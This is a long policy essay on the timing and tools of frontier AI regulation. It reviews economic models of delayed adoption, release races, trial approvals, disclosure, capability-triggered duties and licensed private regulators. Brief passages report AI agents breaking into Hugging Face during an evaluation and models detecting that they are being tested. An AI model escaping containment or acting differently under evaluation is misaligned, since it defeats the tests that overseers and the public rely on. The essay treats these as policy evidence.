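When p = 0.3, k = 0.5 and H = 60, the government should wait only if it is at least 70% likely to act on what it learns. Real governments' records do not justify that much confidence that they will act. Britain keeps putting off its frontier AI bill, Canada's bill lapsed, and Australia turned to frontier safety only after a breach.

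Waiting can also make later action less likely. Skladany warns in *Adaptive AI Laws* that legislators who wait too long may face "a new cadre of billionaires ready to capture future regulatory processes". A richer industry can raise the cost of changing its practices and lobby harder against a law. If k rises to 2 while q is 0.5 and H is 60, waiting costs 15.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

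- Early laws are also hard to repeal. A law written on little evidence may address the wrong problem, yet auditors and companies that have already paid to comply will have reasons to defend it. If such mistakes add 2.5 to the cost of acting now, waiting wins again even when k = 2 and the government is certain to act later. Early laws are not always rigid, though, since the EU rewrote parts of its AI Act before they applied.
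- A late law may not work. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before anyone knows how bad the disease is. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves.
- Information is neither free nor certain. In the model, waiting always reveals the truth. In practice, a government may wait for years and learn very little.
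- The law is all or nothing. A duty to report incidents would cost much less than a licensing system and would supply some of the missing information.
- Averages hide catastrophes. If H is 10,000, a 1% chance of high risk is enough to make waiting the more expensive choice, even when k = 0.5 and the government is 90% likely to act in time.

The harm from acting now is also in dispute. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that companies already tend to invest too little in innovation, and that overly strict rules worsen this and reduce experimentation. Some evidence comes from medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. But the fall in patenting does not show whether the missing implants would have been safe.

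### Slow adoption while society learns

Most published models are about how fast to adopt or release AI, which is different from when to pass a law. If a model recommends slow adoption and companies prefer to move fast, the government has to regulate early to slow them down. An economist who favours slow adoption may therefore disagree with Rinehart about when to regulate.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. They make three main assumptions:

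- Society learns about the danger simply as time passes, however many sectors use the technology.
- If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.
- The damage grows with the technology's capability, so a more powerful system does more harm when people misuse it.

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, and so makes a future disaster less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, and a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. The chance that it is harmful falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. In the model, a sector should switch to the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the loss if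 it can't.

In the model, the best adoption path starts slowly and then accelerates. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, about 3% of sectors use it after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. Full adoption takes slightly over 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, its potential damage also grows faster. Second, when benefits keep growing quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it.

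In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with uses that are profitable but dangerous. Disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. A tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about the damage in every sector. A simpler policy would ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

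The 40 to 60 years are not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the existential risk of about 10% that AI experts gave in a survey, so as to include lesser disasters, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about the other numbers. The direction of the result is more useful than its size, because it gives a government that is learning about an irreversible danger a reason to restrain adoption while it learns.

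Quiet years may not be reassuring when the company knows more than the government. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a developer that learns privately about its technology, and look for the policy that works best under the worst kind of learning. In that worst case, nothing bad happens for a long time and the developer becomes just optimistic enough to continue, even though the regulator would stop if it held the same belief. A steady tax on research cannot prevent this "weak optimism", but a hard limit on development can. This resembles the normalisation of deviance in the *Challenger* case, except that the developer in the model interprets the evidence correctly and accepts more risk than society would.

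### Learning from use

In the main model of Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), people can discover a harm only once the technology is in use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with the "lab learning" of Acemoglu and Lensman, in which evidence arrives with time.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if it proves harmful, does damage of 30 in each. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. A government that couldn't learn whether AI is harmful would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below one third. But if the government can learn from use and reverse its decision, it should adopt AI fully even when the chance of harm is 40%. It expects to lose 2 in the first period (10 − 0.4 × 30), but full use shows whether AI is harmful.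 The 60% chance that AI is safe and the government can keep it is worth 5.4 (0.6 × 10 × 0.9), which is more than the expected loss.

With these numbers, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 49%. The January 2024 draft has a sign error in the formula for this limit, which should be (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period.

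If the government cannot reverse adoption, being able to learn can either raise or lower the level at which it starts. At a 30% chance of harm, a government that could not learn would adopt fully, while one that could learn would start at about 59% of full adoption to limit the damage it might be unable to stop. At 35%, a government that could not learn would adopt nothing, but one that could learn would start at about 46% to learn more about the risk. The table shows the general pattern relative to a government that cannot learn. An optimistic government expects more benefit than damage, and a pessimistic one expects the opposite.

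| How people discover harm | If the government can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, usually faster if pessimistic |
| In a lab, as time passes | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where evidence comes from. Each assumption fits some AI risks. Laboratory tests could not have shown how months of conversation with a companion chatbot would affect lonely teenagers, and the operator could change the service once the harm was known. A developer can test whether a model helps people make pathogens without releasing it, and society should not learn the answer from an attack. The case for fast adoption is weakest for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the weights after release.

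Learning about an AI system through lab tests is safer than learning from its public use only if the lab can contain the system. Containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. It assumes that scaling up a technology is irreversible and that the company may ignore some of the harm to others. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. Keeping to this policy stays in the regulator's interest, so the company can't expect to gain by waiting for the regulator to change its mind. The model does not determine where the cap should be or how to enforce it.

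### Controlled trials

Gans assumes that more use brings proportionately more knowledge. If a small trial reveals almost as much as a full release, the reason for fast adoption largely disappears. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model such trials in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

In one model, a single developer has an AI product that may harm people who do not buy it. In the first period, the developer can release it to everyone or to a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal any harm, and a large enough trial is certain to. In the second period, the developer decides whether to sell the product or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic about the risk than society is, and the government cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

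Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the damage. This works in this model if the developer and society have the same beliefs, but not if the developer is too optimistic. A developer that is certain its product is harmless expects to pay no tax, so the tax does not deter it. The government could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects, adjusted for the developer's optimism. But the developer could then lower its bill by pretending to be worried.

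With a two-stage rule, the regulator can solve the problem without asking what the developer believes. If the risk is low from the start, the regulator approves the product at once. Otherwise, it limits the product to a trial of a certain size, then approves a full release or orders a withdrawal. The rule therefore delays only uncertain products.

The UK's financial regulator adopted a similar method in 2015, when it began to let firms test new products on limited groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since followed. Pilot schemes for driverless cars also restrict where and how companies can operate.

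This model weakens the argument for relying on lawsuits until the risks are clear. A successful negligence claim resembles a tax on damage, because the developer pays after the harm. If frontier developers believe their models are safer than outsiders think, the threat of damages will restrain them too little. This belief is hard to measure, but competition rewards companies for believing their releases are safe, as well as for releasing quickly.

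The two-stage rule depends on being able to undo the trial. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its servers, but it can't run a limited trial of published weights if the first users can copy them. The regulator also needs to see the results and have the power to refuse approval, which neither California's nor New York's frontier law provides. The model therefore supports delaying a full release only once a government has given someone the authority to delay it.

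### Delays and standards in a release race

Unlike these models, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) includes a race between two companies to release first. The longer each company spends on development, the better its product becomes and the less harm it does. Whichever company releases first wins the larger share of the market, so both release earlier than they would like and well before the best time for society.

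A mandatory waiting period makes this worse under Qi's assumptions. A company must announce that its model is ready, stop developing it, and wait a fixed time before release. Since the first announcement wins the market, each company announces earlier to make up for the wait. The model is released on the same date as before but is less finished. If the waiting period is longer than the original development time, companies announce immediately, and the public gets the worst possible model after a long wait.

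In Qi's numerical example, quality runs from 0 to 1 and companies release at time 0.38, when quality is about 0.32. A waiting period of half that length leaves the release date unchanged but lowers quality to about 0.17. A minimum quality standard makes companies keep working until time 2.64, when quality is about 0.93. The standard works because a company cannot meet it by announcing early. A tax on harm also helps, but it closes only 54% of the welfare gap between no policy and the ideal standard, because companies still race to be first.

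According to Qi, the waiting period backfires only if development stops during the wait, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first comes from the announcement. If companies can keep improving their models, the delay raises quality.

The testing arrangements of June 2026 probably do not meet all three conditions, because Trump's published order mentions no freeze on development. Qi's model also leaves out one benefit of delay, which is that a limited release gives selected partners time to fix flaws in their own systems. China's security assessments may come closer to a freeze, but Qi does not measure whether they have lowered quality.

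The recommendation of a minimum standard relies on another strong assumption, that a better model is always safer. Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that damage increases with capability. Each assumption can be true of some dangers. More work usually makes a model less likely to give a false medical answer, but can also make it better at hacking. For dangers like hacking, a standard that measures general quality would let the most dangerous models through, so the standard has to measure safety itself. Europe's difficulty in writing technical standards shows how hard that is. Qi accepts that a standard nobody can define precisely may work like a plain delay.

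### Whether extra time makes AI safer

In Qi's waiting period, developers do nothing to improve the model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what happens if they spend the time on safety research. His answer depends on how productive that research is, which nobody has measured.

Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1%. It also promises not to delay any stage of development by more than 12 months, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Development would take 18 months without the regulator, so the company has at most 30 months.

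With no protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved almost six times. At the estimated productivity, a company that used all its computing power for safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. If the research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, 30 months are not enough and no policy can keep both promises.

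If safety research is productive enough, doing it first reduces the loss from delay. In this scenario, the company's computing power quadruples every year. After a year devoted to safety, it can therefore follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety research. Under this kind of policy, Gan calculates an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

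These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 75% is a scenario, not a measurement. The argument does not depend on it. A pause helps if researchers use it to develop protection, but it cannot undo risks that companies took before it began. A government that delays a safety rule without funding or requiring research does not get this benefit.

### When delay is strategic and when it is harmful

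Delay is strategic if a government is likely to learn something that would change its decision, can repair the harm done in the meantime, can still change companies' practices at a reasonable cost, and will probably act on what it learns. Falling far short on any one of these conditions can make waiting the worse choice.

A government can make its delay more credible by naming the official who will decide, setting a date, and announcing what evidence would lead it to act. It can also build its capacity to regulate while it waits, as *Radical Optionality* proposes. South Korea's year without fines is a good example of strategic delay, because the duties already apply. The EU's postponement for high-risk systems has a fixed end date, which makes later action likely, but it also lets more products escape the rules.

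The American decision in 2024 to monitor open weights would have been more clearly strategic if the government had also secured a right to test the strongest models before publication. Waiting is harder to defend for internal use, because a government learns very little by waiting when it cannot see the systems. Null preemption is worse still, because it stops the states from trying rules that could supply evidence.

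A good outcome does not prove that a delay was wise. In 2023, critics of the AI race called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the call looked premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They may be right, but if the chance of high risk is 30%, a government that waits will avoid harm 70% of the time, even when waiting is the worse choice.

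## Rules that can be made before the risks are well understood

A government that isn't ready to pass a full safety law can still require reports from companies on what they find, hire people who understand those reports, and write rules that take effect only if a danger appears.

### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality*, an essay that Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI published in April 2026, argues for this approach at length. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

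- Developers may well build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
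- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology has arrived.

Winter and Bullock leave the first assumption to other writers. Events have supported the last two assumptions. In June 2026, an administration that opposed new AI regulation still forced two of Anthropic's models offline, and most of the technical standards the EU requested in 2023 were unfinished three years later.

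Winter and Bullock argue against leaving AI to the market, even though they think excessive regulation made nuclear power too expensive and that many people died from air pollution as a result. Hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, they argue, and transformative AI might matter as much to armies. If governments will step in eventually, companies also benefit from competent regulators, because an unprepared government is likely to act harshly or clumsily. The hasty and largely unexplained withdrawal of Anthropic's models two months later fits this prediction fairly well.

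The essay opposes strict early rules and criticizes the precautionary principle, which in its most extreme form forbids anything that its maker cannot prove safe. It argues that such a rule would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future while authoritarian states continued the research, and that the rule ignores the harm regulation can do, including the loss of AI systems that might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The essay admits that nobody can calculate whether the benefits exceed the risks, so it relies on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually helped society in the long run. This is its weakest step, because the usual record of new technologies is a poor guide to one that the essay itself compares to nuclear weapons.

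### Opposite lessons from the early Internet

Winter and Bullock use the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to question whether regulators can foresee problems and write detailed rules in time, as some people who reject the precautionary principle still hope. Record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of music, so Congress required manufacturers of digital recorders to build in a system that blocked copies of copies, and to pay royalties on recorders and blank tapes. Then people began to copy music on personal computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a portable MP3 player, because the player took its music from a computer's hard drive. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early Internet looks much better in hindsight.

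*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Internet. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the security weaknesses in the Internet's original design show how early choices create path dependence, in which later choices build on earlier ones until changing course becomes very difficult. They want developers to build safety into early designs, and they warn that the opportunity to set good rules may not last. They don't claim to know whether the most extreme warnings about AI are correct, but they say that if those warnings are correct, inaction now would be extremely harmful.

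The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about industry rules and the other about network design. A government could have left Internet companies free to invent new services and still paid for better security. The hands-off account is also too simple, since *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) describes the Internet's early governance as a mixture of industry collaboration, legislative oversight and older law adapted to new uses.

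Some early product rules have lasted. Bommasani and colleagues cite seat belts, which Volvo introduced in their modern form in 1959 and the US government required in new cars from 1968. Carmakers opposed the requirement, but belts did not interfere with what people bought cars for. The seat belt rule addressed a danger that would exist in any car, whereas the 1992 Act depended on people continuing to copy music with one kind of machine. For AI, the comparison favours early rules about information and irreversible acts over those that prescribe a technical design.

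### What the measures would cost

Winter and Bullock propose a long list of measures:

- Companies would publish general safety information and send sensitive details to a federal agency. Auditors would later check whether the companies' policies were adequate and whether they followed them.
- Employees could report serious dangers to the government without retaliation, even if nobody had broken a law.
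- Agencies, allied governments and companies would share safety information, with guidance that this does not violate antitrust law.
- Regulators could update definitions such as "frontier model" without a new statute.
- Governments would test models themselves and support independent evaluators. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in statute and more money.
- The US government would write voluntary security standards for protecting model weights and could make them a condition of federal contracts.
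- Governments would pay more for technical staff, and the US might keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

They also want Congress to preempt state AI laws only after it has settled the federal approach. "Radical" refers mainly to public spending, on which they would accept almost no limit. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they think even Britain spends far too little. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its political enemies.

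They describe the burden on companies as negligible. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which they say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies that commented on the rule wanted changes to its details but did not object to the basic idea.

An email describing a company's tests costs little if the company has already paid for the tests. The leading developers have, but a new competitor would have to run them first. Winter and Bullock accept that audits cost more than reports and that whistleblower laws may lead to some frivolous lawsuits. In announcing *Radical Optionality*, LawAI also concedes that some safety measures impose costs on innovation. The opposition that got third-party evaluation removed from New York's bill was fierce, which suggests that some opponents expected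 a real burden, though companies may also have feared what evaluators would find.

The claim is convincing for confidential reports and government hiring, and plausible for well-designed audits. It is much less convincing for conditional rules, which the essay also recommends. These rules impose little burden until a model meets the condition, but they may then keep a finished product off the market.

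Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that early rules also have political drawbacks. A rule against a future danger creates paperwork at once, but its benefits come later and few people notice them. Leicht thought the campaigns of 2023 and 2024 had used up goodwill and taught opponents to work together. He also expected that warnings that did not come true quickly would make politicians doubt later ones. He favored concentrating on building government institutes that test AI, because they attract little opposition and give credible advice when a danger becomes clearer.

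California passed SB 53 within a year of his essay, so the defeat of SB 1047 did not prevent another attempt. But the new law was much weaker, roughly as he would have expected. He acknowledges that his advice assumes smaller accidents will come before any very large one.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

A good disclosure rule separates what companies publish from what they tell only the government. A company can publish a summary of its safety tests, but it should give the exact method for getting past a model's safeguards only to officials who can keep it secret. Incident reports cover what goes wrong after the tests.

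Bommasani and colleagues explain that legislators who require incident reports have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file it and who may read it. They recommend starting with a short list of clearly defined harms and extending it as reports reveal new ones. They would require developers to report and let users do so voluntarily. In the United States, NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports on the regulator's behalf, so people can describe their own mistakes without writing directly to the agency that might punish them.

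These rules stop secrecy from becoming normal at AI companies. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. A company that has to record incidents from the start will probably build record-keeping into its products, which is easier than adding it later.

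Compliance can be low even where the law requires reporting, as with reactions to vaccines. A long list of reportable events can make the serious ones hard to find, but a short list can leave out near misses. SB 53's definition of a critical incident, for example, might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Somebody also has to read the reports. The US cybersecurity agency's system for mandatory reports of cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits to be far greater.

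### Duties triggered by a measured capability

Legislators can also turn the conditional promises in companies' safety frameworks into law. For example, a statute could say that if a model can break into more than a tenth of a set of well-defended test computers, its developer must give the government 30 days to examine it before publishing the weights. Developers of weaker models would have no new duty beyond the test. Legislators would have to decide what should happen when a dangerous model appears, but they would not have to predict when one will.

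A rule made before the risks are well understood stops developers from applying habits they formed with harmless models to dangerous ones. It also lets legislators settle the consequences before any company has a finished product to defend.

The main difficulty is measuring the capability, so legislators often use a substitute, such as the cost of training. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the law would have been obsolete almost at once. The $6 million leaves out earlier experiments, so it understates the model's full cost, but a fixed spending threshold would still have become outdated.

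*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many thresholds would also have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at the end. Developers now change their models almost weekly, so Ball would regulate the company instead of each model.

Testing the capability directly avoids these substitutes, but a developer can do so only once the model exists, whereas it can estimate computing power before training starts. A test result can therefore trigger duties on release, but not on the training that produced the model. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a developer that wants to avoid the consequences of a high score has a reason not to test thoroughly. Capability thresholds can also be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its own.

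A statute could make the duty apply unless the developer shows that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This approach would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also delay more of the harmless ones. An agency could revise the tests faster than a legislature, but some democratic control would be lost. Winter and Bullock accept that loss if the law limits what the agency may decide and elected officials supervise the agency.

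### Expiry dates that force a fresh decision

A law with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it. This can stop a mistaken early rule from surviving just because nobody repeals it. The Audio Home Recording Act has no expiry date and is still in force. If it had expired after five years, Congress would have had to consider whether anyone still needed it.

Expiry dates are safer on exemptions, permissions and preemption than on basic safety duties. If a safety duty expires, company policy governs again, so developers only have to block its renewal to escape it. If a permission expires, the company that benefits from it has to ask for another.

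American copyright law has an example of the safer kind. A 1998 statute prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for uses such as security research. Each exemption lasts three years, after which its supporters must request it again. Repeating these requests took so much work that in 2018 the Copyright Office began using short petitions to recommend renewing exemptions that nobody seriously opposed. The change saved effort but made renewal more automatic.

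Legislators must vote to keep a law that has an expiry date, but they may do so without examining the evidence. Congress repeatedly extended its temporary ban on internet access taxes, then made it permanent. A statute could require an independent report on incidents and compliance costs a few months before it expires. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a milder approach, in which agencies regularly review what companies must report and legislators adjust outdated thresholds. Under this approach, a rule stays in force if nobody acts, which is better than expiry for a safety duty but worse for a mistaken rule.

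### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private companies and nonprofits to do the technical work of regulation. The government would decide what result it wants, and every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would write detailed requirements, test the developer's models and penalise violations. Regulators would compete on price and efficiency, and the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required result.

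In one example, the government wants to stop terrorists from using frontier models to make biological weapons. It sets a date by which each developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts grants licences only to companies whose tests give high confidence that a model does not add to what terrorists could already do. The panel relies on its own judgment at first and adopts more precise measures as the science improves. The government can therefore start before anyone knows the best test.

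Such a system stops developers' own tests from becoming the accepted definition of safety. An ordinary audit may not prevent this. Under the draft Great American AI Act, for instance, licensed auditors would have assessed frameworks that the developers had written.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) instead favor voluntary standards negotiated by companies, academics and civil society groups. They call this approach "second-best" because the standards are not binding and industry may dominate the process. But they think standards adapt faster than statutes and work more easily across borders.

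Hadfield and Clark reply that engineers can write standards for steam boilers because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode. They argue that elected governments should decide what makes a hiring algorithm fair, because people disagree about it. The standards are also hard for the public to inspect. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards and were not allowed to share them. Frontier safety resembles both boilers and hiring algorithms, since almost everyone opposes bioterrorism, but how much risk to accept in return for a useful model is a political question.

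A market for regulators could fail if only a handful of companies develop frontier models. There may not be enough work for several regulators, and one that depends on a single client will be reluctant to offend it. Regulators may also attract clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak government oversight of Boeing's self-certification as warnings. They conclude that governments would still need money and technical staff to supervise the private regulators. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy these services, though he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before the company existed.

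Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer that met a private body's standards would gain protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. His proposal includes safeguards against private bodies competing to be lenient, and a voluntary scheme would be easier to pass than a mandatory one. But a careless developer could stay out, and when a certified developer's model was misused, the people harmed would lose a right to sue the developer, even though the value of the certificate is uncertain.

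Another problem is the supply of auditors. When Carvão and colleagues proposed a market for AI audits in March 2025, they acknowledged that it did not yet exist and warned of "audit and process theater". A few organisations now evaluate models inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies chose these evaluators and set the terms.

### Whether weak rules legitimise existing practice

A weak early rule may do more harm than no rule if it makes existing practice look officially approved. Cigarette warnings are one example. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies had lobbied for this mild wording and fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have required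 a skull and crossbones. The weaker federal rule preempted the states' efforts. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a later version of the law also blocked some claims by smokers that the companies should have warned them more clearly.

Some scholars see a similar danger in AI disclosure laws and call it "transparency washing". A company publishes a long safety document, politicians cite it as proof that they have acted, and the company's conduct stays the same.

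Supporters of early disclosure reply that stronger rules need evidence, which weak rules can produce. California's data breach law, for instance, began with a narrower list of personal information, which legislators extended several times as evidence of new threats appeared.

SB 53 is closer to the breach law than to the cigarette label. The label produced no evidence about smoking and stopped states from adopting stricter rules, while the breach law revealed incidents and left legislators free to strengthen it. Under SB 53, developers must send California regular summaries of their risks, and Illinois was able to pass a stricter law. However, officials don't receive the underlying test data, and federal preemption could stop states from building on what they learn.

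The reply still depends on somebody acting on the evidence. Good evidence that smoking caused cancer existed in the 1950s, and tobacco companies delayed the response by funding efforts to cast doubt on it. Legislators can make delay harder by deciding in advance what response a finding will require. If a certain kind of incident occurs twice in a year, for example, an agency might have to propose a stricter rule within six months or explain publicly why it has not.

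### Which tools suit which practices

The most useful tool for irreversible acts, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, is a duty triggered by capability, with a test before publication and a power to delay. Incident reports and expiry dates on the permission to publish would come too late. Winter and Bullock's plan is weak here. They note that a company with well-protected weights can choose to delay a release, but a developer that wants to publish its weights will not choose to delay. The government therefore needs at least one binding rule, though a narrow one, to keep its options open. The rule's value is limited while developers abroad can publish equally capable models.

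To regulate hidden practices such as internal use, the government first has to learn which models exist and what they do. It needs confidential reports, protected whistleblowers and outside evaluators with regular access. Rules should apply to the company, as Ball suggests, because there may be no release to regulate. Biosecurity rules are a precedent because they cover research inside a laboratory even if nothing leaves the building. Rules triggered by a model's capabilities become useful once outsiders can check the tests.

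Legislators have more room to experiment with rules for practices that companies can change later at modest cost, such as how often a chatbot reminds users that it is not human. They can set a simple rule, collect incident reports, and require a new decision after a few years. But where children are at risk, the government should receive reports within days and have the power to order a change before the next scheduled review.
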